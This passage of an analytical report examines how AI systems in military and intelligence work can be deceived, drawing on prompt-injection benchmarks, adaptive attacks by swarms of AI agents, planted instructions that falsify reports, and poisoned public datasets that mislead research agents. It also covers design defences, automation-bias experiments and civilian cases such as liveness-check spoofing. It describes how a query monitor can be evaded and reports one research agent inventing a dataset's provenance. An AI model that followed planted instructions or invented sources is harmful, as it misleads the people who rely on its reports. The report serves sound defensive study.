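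On a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the measured success rate against Opus 4.8 rose to 5.5 percent, slightly below the 7 percent expected if attempts were independent (1 − 0.995¹⁵).

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases, and with 100 attempts, in 63 percent. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99 percent of cases. The attack evidently worked quickly in some cases and failed all 100 times in others. Opus 5's rate of 0.2 percent comes from a different benchmark, so comparing it with Opus 4.5's 4.7 percent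 doesn't measure how much the models improved.

A low success rate per attempt matters less when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Someone who planted 1,000 documents, each with a 0.2 percent chance of working, could expect two to work. If all 1,000 used the same wording, they would tend to fail together, and a large batch of odd documents might attract attention. But an attacker has many opportunities to vary the documents when a system takes in millions of pages a day.

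Some published figures are for a whole product rather than the model alone. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. That is a good result, but it is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 2.3 percent. Earlier browser tests show how much the surrounding software contributes. Anthropic reported that its internal attacker succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The attacker adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

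Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, and its tests of that model make comparison even harder. According to the system card, the injection tests include a filter that can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The results are relevant to customers with the same setup, but a defence ministry that ran the model without the filter couldn't rely on them.

### An attacker that learns from failure

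*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts how attackers who revised their text after each failure beat twelve defences more than 90 percent of the time, although those defences had looked almost perfect on fixed tests. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether the newest models had changed this. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1 percent of the time against attacks replayed from the Gray Swan competition.

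The team built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task with several tools. Text planted in the last tool's reply had to make the agent take one specific, unrelated action. In one example, an agent that has just booked a tutoring session must also enter blood pressure readings in a health record. To find text that worked, 16 copies of an AI model shared notes and scores, with up to 320 attempts between them. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were:

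| Model under attack | Beaten within 150 attempts | Beaten within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly harder to fool than the others, but its failures more than doubled when the number of attempts roughly doubled. The last three models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. An army might choose one to keep its data on its own computers, but it would then have to provide nearly all the protection itself.

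The results also depended on the attacker's ability. None of the three Flash models beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when leading the attack, so a developer who had tested only with those attackers would have reported perfect resistance.

These rates are higher than a customer would face, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model. They also asked for harmless actions, to test whether a model follows an attacker's instructions separately from whether it recognises dangerous ones. A model that logs a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send out a secret file. The researchers argue that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as when software lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. In a smaller test with the outer defences on and a weaker attacker, their method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios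 within 25 attempts.

The attacking software also received a score after every attempt, which matters more for military use. An outsider gets no such feedback from a classified system, and would have to search for an attack on a similar public model and hope that it also worked on the classified one.

### Instructions that falsify a report

Most of these experiments count actions such as sending, deleting or booking something. An intelligence summary can do damage even if the software takes no action, because a commander acts on it. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) comes closer to this case by testing models that turned technical documents into compliance reports. The documents were invented and contained planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent against the older GPT-4o, and 84 to 90 percent against three small open-weight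 models.

Success rates against Sonnet 5 varied widely by kind of attack. Instructions to override its task never worked, and instructions to suppress information worked 5 percent of the time. Attempts to break the report's format worked 1 percent of the time, and attempts to leak data worked 2 percent. If the remaining kind, falsification, made up a fifth of the test, it must have worked about 45 percent of the time to produce the model's overall average. Against GPT-4o, falsification worked every time. A model may therefore recognise a blatant attempt to take it over but still copy a false statement into a report. An attacker can also get a false statement copied without giving the model any instructions.

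### Corrupted data with no instructions

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested false content alone. They altered copies of real public datasets on five subjects and put the copies where AI research agents would look for data. The altered datasets contained no instructions to the agents and no trigger words. Unlike poisoned training data, they did not change the models.

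One genuine dataset recorded traffic stops by the Philadelphia police until the middle of 2018 and showed that the share involving Black drivers had barely changed. The researchers added invented records up to the end of 2024, with a rising trend in one version and a falling trend in the other. They also wrote a description file that supported the false finding. The other subjects were discrimination in hiring, immigration and birth rates, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI tools on motivation.

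Three agents then received research questions that mentioned no dataset: Claude Code with Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent ran five times on every combination of five subjects, two opposite falsehoods and three wordings of the question, for a total of 450 runs across the three agents.

The agents downloaded the corrupted dataset in 84 percent of runs. They reported its false findings without any warning in 49.6 percent of runs, and with a caveat or some doubt in another 10 percent. Gemini was wholly misled in 62 percent of its runs, Claude in 55 percent and Codex in 31 percent. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to error. In one run, an agent claimed that the fake dataset came from a pre-registered study, although nothing in the files indicated this. Some agents criticised the genuine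 data, repeating complaints from the fake description.

All 450 runs included a corrupted dataset, so the study didn't directly measure how often the agents would have reached the same conclusions without one. Testing opposite falsehoods partly makes up for this. The rising and falling versions misled the agents about equally often (58 and 60 percent of the time, counting partial successes), which would be hard to explain if the agents were just repeating what they already believed.

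Agents reached the false conclusion in 61 percent of runs when the question had the shortest wording, but in 27 percent when it asked for a critical analysis. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this drop to agents not downloading the fake data. That appears to be only part of the reason, because in their figures the share reaching the false conclusion also fell among agents that had downloaded the data, from about 68 to 35 percent. Agents often decided that the dataset didn't suit the question, without suspecting that it was fake.

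The researchers then tried two controls in another 450 runs. In one, they told the agent to behave like a careful, sceptical scientist. In the other, they added five checks on each dataset: whether credible papers cite it, how widely people use it, whether its numbers look odd, whether related datasets agree with it, and whether someone might have manipulated it.

| Instructions to the agent | Fully or partly misled | Flagged the data |
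|---|---|---|
| Short question only | 77% | 8% |
| Sceptical scientist | 55% | 31% |
| Sceptical scientist and five checks | 9% | 77% |

With the five checks, no run ended with an agent wholly misled. The agents advised against genuine datasets in only three cases, or 2 percent. However, whoever altered the data had not tried to pass these checks. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest sign of a fake, so an attacker who corrupted several sources in the same way would be harder to catch. An attacker could also use fake accounts to inflate the number of downloads.

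Using several agents is another defence, because the agents tended to miss different fakes. If the researchers had accepted a warning from any of the three agents, they would have caught 72 percent of the fakes with the sceptical-scientist instruction, instead of 31 percent.

### From research agents to open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence is analysis based on public material such as news, social media, satellite pictures and ship tracks. An agent doing this work would go through much the same steps as the research agents, starting from a broad question, choosing its own sources and writing up a conclusion. Like a foreign intelligence service, the attacker in the experiment had to guess what people would ask, because one researcher altered the data while another independently wrote the questions.

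The closest match to the experiments by Gyevnár and colleagues is analysis of public tables, such as those of shipments, flights or electricity use. They tested only tables, so their results may not apply to photographs and posts. They also chose disputed social questions, on which a model may be easier to sway than on whether a bridge is still standing.

The search was also partly artificial. To avoid spreading falsehoods, the researchers kept the fakes in private storage and gave the agents a special search tool that made the fakes look public. The tool also returned many genuine datasets, but an attacker on the open internet might have more trouble getting fakes noticed. Intelligence analysts may have secret sources to compare with the public ones, and they expect enemies to lie. The controls suggest that an agent told to expect deception would probably do better than one given a short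 neutral question. But the false report about a Chinese ship, though nobody planted it, shows that such care can't be taken for granted.

None of these experiments used a military or intelligence task. The tool scenarios in the Gray Swan competition came from areas such as shopping, medicine, finance and home automation, and Google DeepMind's came from everyday services such as weather, travel and banking. These laboratory experiments tested the kinds of model that armed forces use, but they did not measure how often an attack on an intelligence summary would succeed. Armed forces may have tested this without publishing the results. The British and American AI institutes have the full set of attacks from the competition and could try them on military tasks.

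### Designing around the weakness

The easiest defences to add leave the decision to a model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. A second model can also screen what the first one reads or check what it does. Meta's version cut successful attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 percent on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, according to VentureBeat, but adaptive attackers have beaten defences that did well on fixed tests of this kind. Screening could be especially awkward for intelligence work, because captured documents are full of genuine orders and a filter that removed everything resembling a command might remove what the analyst was looking for.

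A stricter approach limits what the system can do once it has read untrusted material. The software labels each piece of text by its source and passes the label on to anything derived from it. A fixed rule then blocks certain actions, such as sending a message outside the network, if the request carries an "untrusted" label. Microsoft's FIDES works this way. Ordinary program code enforces the rule, so persuasive text can't override it. But almost every useful intelligence product draws on some untrusted source. If one intercepted message is enough to label a whole assessment untrusted, the system may have to stop for approval at nearly every step.

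Designers can also separate reading from acting, as CaMeL does. Suppose an officer wants software to read 50 field reports and request a drone flight over each new sighting of vehicles. One model, which never sees the reports, writes the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads each report and fills in a form with the location, type and number of vehicles. An order hidden in a report can't add a new action to the plan, because the form has no place for one. But the form also leaves out useful information, such as a warning that the road is mined, and the software can't change its plan when a report reveals something unexpected. These limits matter less the more closely a task resembles filling in forms.

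Neither design would stop a false sighting from putting the wrong location in the form and sending the drone there. They also give little protection to a summary, because the text is itself the product and the software takes no further action that a rule could block. Summarising each document separately would at least prevent an instruction planted in one from affecting the summary of another. But the model would then be less able to connect a fuel delivery in one report with a troop movement in the next, and making such connections is often the reason for using it.

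Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in systems that act on their own. The simplest way to do that is to have a person approve each action, but this slows down systems that armies buy for their speed. The person also has to notice that something is wrong. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final answer, and the full logs are too long and complicated for most people to inspect.

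## Experiments with people who rely on machine advice

Several experiments have tested how often people reject wrong advice from a machine. Most used volunteers and gave them advice that was wrong at random, not by an enemy's design.

People can trust a machine's advice too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Automation bias can lead them to act on a false alarm (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alarm came (an error of omission). With algorithm aversion, they reject advice even though they have reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

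An attacker can exploit either mistake, using automation bias to get a missile fired at a decoy or algorithm aversion to get staff to ignore true alerts. Suppose a system detects 90 percent of real launchers and staff act on 90 percent of its alerts, so they respond to 81 percent of the launchers. The enemy then plants many false alarms that it wants staff to recognize as fake, until they act on only half the alerts. Staff now respond to 45 percent of the launchers, although the system still detects 90 percent.

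### From a fooled system to a wrong action

A simple formula gives the chance that a planted falsehood leads to action:

P(action) = P(system is fooled) × P(person accepts the result)

If a deception fools the system 30 percent of the time and the person accepts the false result 60 percent of the time, the chance that it gets past both is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 percent. In this example, human approval stops 40 percent of the deceptions that fool the system.

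Whether automation adds risk depends on how often the same trick would work on a person without a machine. Automation has raised the risk from 10 to 18 percent if the trick would work on that person 10 percent of the time, but lowered it from 25 to 18 percent if it would work 25 percent of the time.

The chance that a reviewer accepts the model's error also depends on the type of attack. A realistic dummy tank that fools the model will probably fool a reviewer who looks at the same picture, so the chance of acceptance might be 0.9 and the attack's overall chance of success 0.27. If the model labels a turtle a rifle, the chance of acceptance might be 0.05, which gives an overall chance of 0.015. If the attack hides something, the reviewer has nothing to reject, so the chance of acceptance is close to 1 and the overall chance is close to 0.3.

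The formula leaves out cases where the machine is right and the person is fooled anyway, such as an officer who overrules a correct "decoy" label. If that happened in 5 percent of the remaining 70 percent of cases, the total would rise by 0.035 to about 0.22. A fair comparison with unaided people has to include these cases.

### Enemy aircraft and drone strikes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. This figure includes people who corrected a mistake, so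 it measures the influence of the advice and not the harm it did.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences.

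Both rates are probably too low for the formula, because the number of trials suggests that they include rounds in which participants' first answers were already wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. If both groups did as well in the test as in practice, the cadets abandoned a right answer after bad advice about 11 percent of the time and the civilians about 35 percent.

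The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials. In many of those trials, participants may have kept their answer because it was right and the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Volunteers saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the volunteers answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike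 beforehand so that they would take the task seriously.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of who was right. When it disagreed, the 135 students reversed their answers 58 percent of the time, and the 423 online volunteers did so 67 percent of the time. Across these disagreements, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent among the students and from 65 to 41 percent among the online volunteers. In the online experiment, a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box had nearly as much influence as a talking humanoid.

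Putting the published rates into the formula, with the system fooled 30 percent of the time, gives very different answers:

| Participants and task | Chance of accepting the advice | Chance of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, drone task | 67% | 0.20 |
| Students, drone task | 58% | 0.17 |
| Young civilians, aircraft task | 18% | 0.05 |
| Cadets, aircraft task | 8% | 0.02 |

The drone figures include reversals in which the robot happened to be right. Correcting the aircraft figures for first answers that were already wrong would raise them to roughly 0.1 and 0.03. Even so, the students in the drone task did several times worse than the cadets. A likely reason is that participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice, while those in the drone task had only a fading memory to compare it with. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who deferred to the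 robot had been less sure of their first answers than those who did not.

### Serving soldiers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes the largest experiment with military personnel, which tested 2,015 Israeli participants on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), however, reports strong algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithmic advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

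Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for treating it as established fact, though he adds that a single study should be interpreted with caution.

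The Israeli study and the drone experiment conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Israeli study compared trust in a machine with trust in a human source. For example, officers who approved 80 percent of the strikes proposed by a colleague and 70 percent of those proposed by software would show algorithm aversion, but they would still approve most of the software's false proposals if they could not tell them from true ones. To measure how well officers catch planted targets, researchers would have to include some in an experiment and count how many the officers reject.

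People's accounts of their own trust are weaker evidence, because those who have been swayed might not know or admit it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of machine advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly.

### Advice manipulated on purpose

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how much people trust deliberately manipulated AI advice. A language model wrote persuasive explanations for answers to exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each of the 205 volunteers saw 40 questions, 10 with a correct AI answer and 30 with a wrong answer explained in the same style as the correct ones. The volunteers rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based their rating on.

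Participants relied mainly on the explanation in about 65 percent of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling the two apart, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The most effective explanations cited studies or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. An attacker's false advice would therefore be more persuasive if it read like a dry expert report, which is also how intelligence summaries read.

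The study measured stated trust rather than action, so its scores can't be used directly in the formula. It also compared wrong answers with right ones. Isolating the effect of manipulation would require comparing wrong answers designed to persuade with wrong answers caused by honest mistakes.

*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against teams of people and AI, cites earlier research by Yin and others (2023) on attacks meant to reduce people's trust in AI advice. It also cites a study of how well human readers and a diagnostic model performed on adversarial medical images. Experiments with manipulated exam answers and medical scans are laboratory work from a neighbouring field, so they are at best indirect evidence about targeting.

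### The same trick with and without a machine

Few experiments compare people working with and without automation, which is necessary to tell whether it adds risk. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close, though it studies manipulative websites rather than military deception. Its 22 participants faced 16 kinds of trick, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could stop the agent if they disagreed with it.

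Participants avoided an average of 72 percent of the 16 tricks when working alone and 85 percent when supervising. In the formula, the chance that a trick worked fell from 0.28 to 0.15, so automation reduced the risk. Supervisors did better on ten tricks, equally well on four and worse on two. Two-thirds of the people working alone fell for the pre-ticked box, compared with only a fifth of the supervisors.

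Each figure in this small study comes from about 11 people, and the researchers had picked the agent that best resisted the tricks. Stopping a task also counted as avoiding the trick, and supervisors often stopped when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping is sensible when shopping online. In a headquarters it would block a mistaken strike, but it would also help an enemy who wanted the staff to do nothing.

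Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting no sign of it in 66 percent of tasks, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the manipulated alternatives beside it. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. This narrowed attention could matter more in intelligence work, where the important evidence may be something the software left out.

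### Remedies

The cadets' results are encouraging for training but don't show that it works. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and combat decisions, but it also selects them, and they were better at recognising the aircraft to begin with. Researchers surveyed them in 2025, three years after the civilians, and a larger share of the cadets were men. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences but don't settle on a cause. A fair test would give the training to a randomly chosen half of a group.

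A little knowledge of AI may do harm by making people more likely to change their minds on its advice. In the nine-country survey, people with the least familiarity with AI switched after its advice 19 percent of the time, those in the middle up to 29 percent, and the most familiar 22 percent. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how a short course would affect any one person.

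Telling people how far to trust a system has mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested raised the rate at which people switched their answers by less than two percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, switching 8.5 percent of the time for tested advisers and 4.6 percent for the others, whether the adviser was human or machine. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which is reasonable in ordinary use.

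An attacker can exploit people's trust in a system that has been tested. In both experiments, the adviser described as "tested" was wrong as often as the other. Testing can give similar false reassurance about a manipulated system, because tests on honest inputs don't show how it handles deceptive ones. A displayed confidence score can also mislead people. The digit-recognising network in the earlier experiment was highly confident about pictures of random noise. General warnings may not help much either. The robot in the drone task told people that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them.

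Explanations carry a similar risk. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This clearly helps when the system is sound. But if an enemy has planted evidence in the system's sources, accurately displaying those sources shows the officer that evidence, and greater trust makes the attack more likely to succeed.

An independent second source looks better in theory, although none of these experiments tested one. If a second system has a separate 30 percent chance of being fooled and both must agree, the chance that the reviewer accepts bad advice falls from 0.18 to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. If both systems read the same planted report, it stays at 0.18. Seeing two systems agree may also make the reviewer less careful. If acceptance rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk with independent systems would be 0.081, still less than half the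 original.

To slow decisions down, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. But the volunteers in the drone task had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its advice, and they had no time limit. Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to check, so a pause to request a new drone picture would probably help more than a pause to look again at the old one.

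### Volunteers and trained crews

Online tasks can show what makes people rely on advice, such as uncertainty or having nothing to check it against, but they can't establish how often an air defence crew would accept it. Crews know their equipment, answer for their mistakes and can ask a colleague, which should help them, but they also work long shifts under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures place too much trust in an algorithm, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from operator bias.

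The experiments also used far more bad advice than a real crew would get. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task and three-quarters of the time in the study of persuasive explanations. A working system may be right for weeks before an enemy manipulates it. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A good record could therefore make a rare planted falsehood more likely to succeed than these experiments suggest.

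The aircraft experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only if they received advice. An enemy who hides a launcher is counting on this kind of error.

A better test would use trained crews working full shifts on a familiar system. Testers would plant a few false reports among many true ones and leave some real targets off the list. A matched group would face the same deceptions without the system. Armed forces could include such a test in an ordinary exercise.

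## Attacks recorded against civilian security and trading systems

Banks, email providers and social networks have used automated filters against fraudsters and spammers for about two decades, and their failures become public through courts, newspapers and research papers more often than an army's do. Their experience is the longest public record of how attackers respond when automated decisions block them. Most of these attackers want money, though, so they have little reason to spend more on an attack than it can earn.

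### What gets past a filter

Real attackers mostly guess at what will fool an AI system, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The team, which included researchers at Meta and Norton, examined a commercial product that uses screenshots to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's login page to steal passwords. In July 2022 the product could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most imitated websites. Two of the researchers had to review about half of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to mislead the software. The other 4,500 they reviewed were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo.

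The tricks on the 100 pages were crude, and none required calculating a model's gradients. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Some wrote "Passwrd" instead of "Password".

But the sample contained only pages that the product couldn't classify with confidence. Analysts would never have seen a page altered well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence, so the study was likely to miss the best attacks. The researchers also admit that they can't prove how anyone made a given page, because a lucky guess and a calculated change may look the same. Their evidence shows that simple tricks are common and cause real trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

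Cost is a better reason to expect simple tricks. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, said that calculating an adversarial change is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on all of them.

A 2021 competition shows how easily researchers can misjudge these costs. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would pass them. Four teams got every page past every detector:

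| Place | Queries to the detectors | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

Academic papers often measure the effort an attack requires by counting queries. By that measure, the winners' attack required the least effort, but it relied on expert knowledge of how web pages are built and took the longest. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what their rivals did.

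The fourth team's method would probably fail against a large social network. Facebook's spam defence first checks for scripted activity, which stops most rapid guessing. It then checks whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a spammer's. Models evaluate the content of a post only after these checks. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which check caught it.

Researchers have mostly studied other kinds of attack. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63 percent used images and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five experimented on a real system. Apruzzese and colleagues say these papers leave out much of what attackers do, though not that they are wrong. RAND's voice test, in which ordinary static did more damage than a calculated attack, is consistent with their criticism.

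### When a sturdier model is worth its price

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not pay for robust models, which developers train to resist adversarial inputs. Such training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

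Their argument rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The expected costs per decision are:

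ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models do the same total harm when z = pA, where z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the standard model's accuracy. With an accuracy of 95 percent and one attack in every 100 inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model that is less than 94.05 percent accurate therefore does more harm than good, even if the training is free.

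The usual reply is that armed forces and security services face richer opponents and pay far more for a mistake. The same formulas show how much difference this makes. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even loss is z = kpA ÷ (1 − p + kp). For a model with 95 percent accuracy, that gives:

| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Affordable loss if 0.1% of inputs are attacks | Affordable loss if 1% are attacks |
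|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 times | 0.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 8.6 points | 48 points |

Very rare attacks can also matter. If one input in 100,000 is an attack but each attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the largest acceptable loss is again 8.6 points. Hiding a missile launcher on the first day of a war could easily be such an attack.

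Robust training can lower accuracy by more than that. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained an image-recognition network in the ordinary way and then again to resist attack. Robust training raised its accuracy under a white-box attack from 2 to 52 percent but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 93 to 83 percent. With a loss of about ten points, only one of the six cases in the table justifies a robust model. Even that calculation overstates the model's benefit, because this network still failed almost half the time under attack.

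Raff and colleagues accept much of the reply. They single out governments, which have other states as opponents, banks, which criminals attack continually, and companies whose models end up inside other people's products. They recommend that these organisations assess their risks, then use robust models where the risk is highest. They therefore disagree less with people who worry about military AI than their title suggests. They chose the attack rates in their risk table by judgement, including a rate close to zero for poisoning, so the table can't show how often attacks happen.

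One of their arguments applies poorly to war. They say an attacker with full knowledge of a model usually has an easier way to do harm, since someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could alter the medical record instead. That is sensible for a hospital, but an army that takes a model from a crashed drone gets full knowledge of it without breaking into any of the enemy's computers.

Antivirus software is even easier to obtain. Researchers who reverse-engineered a Cylance product found a list of features that it treated as signs of a safe file. When they added text with those features to malicious files, the product classified the files as safe. Raff and colleagues concede that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies for this attack.

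Elsewhere they prefer cheaper measures, such as restricting who can query a model, retraining it every few months and having people check a random sample of its decisions. Eykholt and colleagues also tested a monitor that looks for many near-identical queries in a row. Used with the robust network, it caught 87 of 100 black-box attacks before they succeeded. Attackers could avoid it almost every time by mixing in enough harmless queries, provided they guessed how far back it checked. No such monitor can detect attackers who practise on their own copy of the model.

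### The Shanghai invoice fraud

Two people in China used other people's faces to pass a government identity check, in the best-documented criminal attack on an AI system of this kind. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district described the method, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The pair, who had been operating since 2018, bought high-resolution photographs and personal details on the black market. They used an app to turn each photograph into a video of a face that nodded, blinked and opened its mouth, the movements a "liveness" check requires to confirm that a real person is present.

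They then used a modified phone that kept its camera off and sent the system the prepared video instead. The system accepted the person as present, and the fraudsters' shell company could issue fake tax invoices to its clients.

The face-matching software may have worked perfectly, because the photographs did show the people whose identities the pair had bought. The liveness check failed, and so did the assumption that whatever a phone sends comes from its camera. The pair did not need to calculate an adversarial pattern or break into the tax authority's computers. This is a documented effect, since the check gave the wrong answer and a court punished the people responsible. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that the sentences included prison and fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $11,000).

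The prosecutors said the group had also used the same method to help others get past apps for government services, security, payments and shopping, according to *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), an article in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News. The article doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded.

English-language sources have exaggerated the money involved. The prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), which is the sum printed on them. The true proceeds were probably far smaller, because a client who uses a fake invoice to claim 100 yuan of expenses avoids only the tax on 100 yuan, and the seller earns a fee. Yet a fact sheet from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, gives "losses of over $77 million". According to both an AVID (2023) entry in the AI Vulnerability Database and Raff and colleagues, the two fraudulently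 obtained that amount.

### A false tweet and a falling market

On 23 April 2013 the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, reported two explosions at the White House and said President Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account after sending phishing emails to the agency's staff, and a group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story. Reuters estimated that the companies in the S&P 500 index had briefly lost about $136 billion in value.

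The hackers broke into a news agency's account, not a trading system. Traders and their software received a false report from a source the traders had good reason to trust. In that respect, the case resembles a planted intelligence report more than an ordinary computer intrusion.

Many accounts blamed trading programs that scan news and social media for alarming words. Such programs existed in 2013, and the speed of the fall suggests that computers placed many of the orders. But people may have sold too, since the tweet took only a couple of seconds to read and gave anyone who believed it a reason to sell. Other programs respond to prices rather than news. When prices fall, they sell or withdraw their offers to buy, which makes the fall steeper whether a person or a program started it.

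To separate these causes, an investigator would need records showing who sold first and what prompted each order. No such records appear to be public. The false report's effect on prices is well documented, but the popular claim that the tweet fooled machines, and that people would have corrected the mistake, is still inferred from timing. People and software may well have made the same mistake at the same time.

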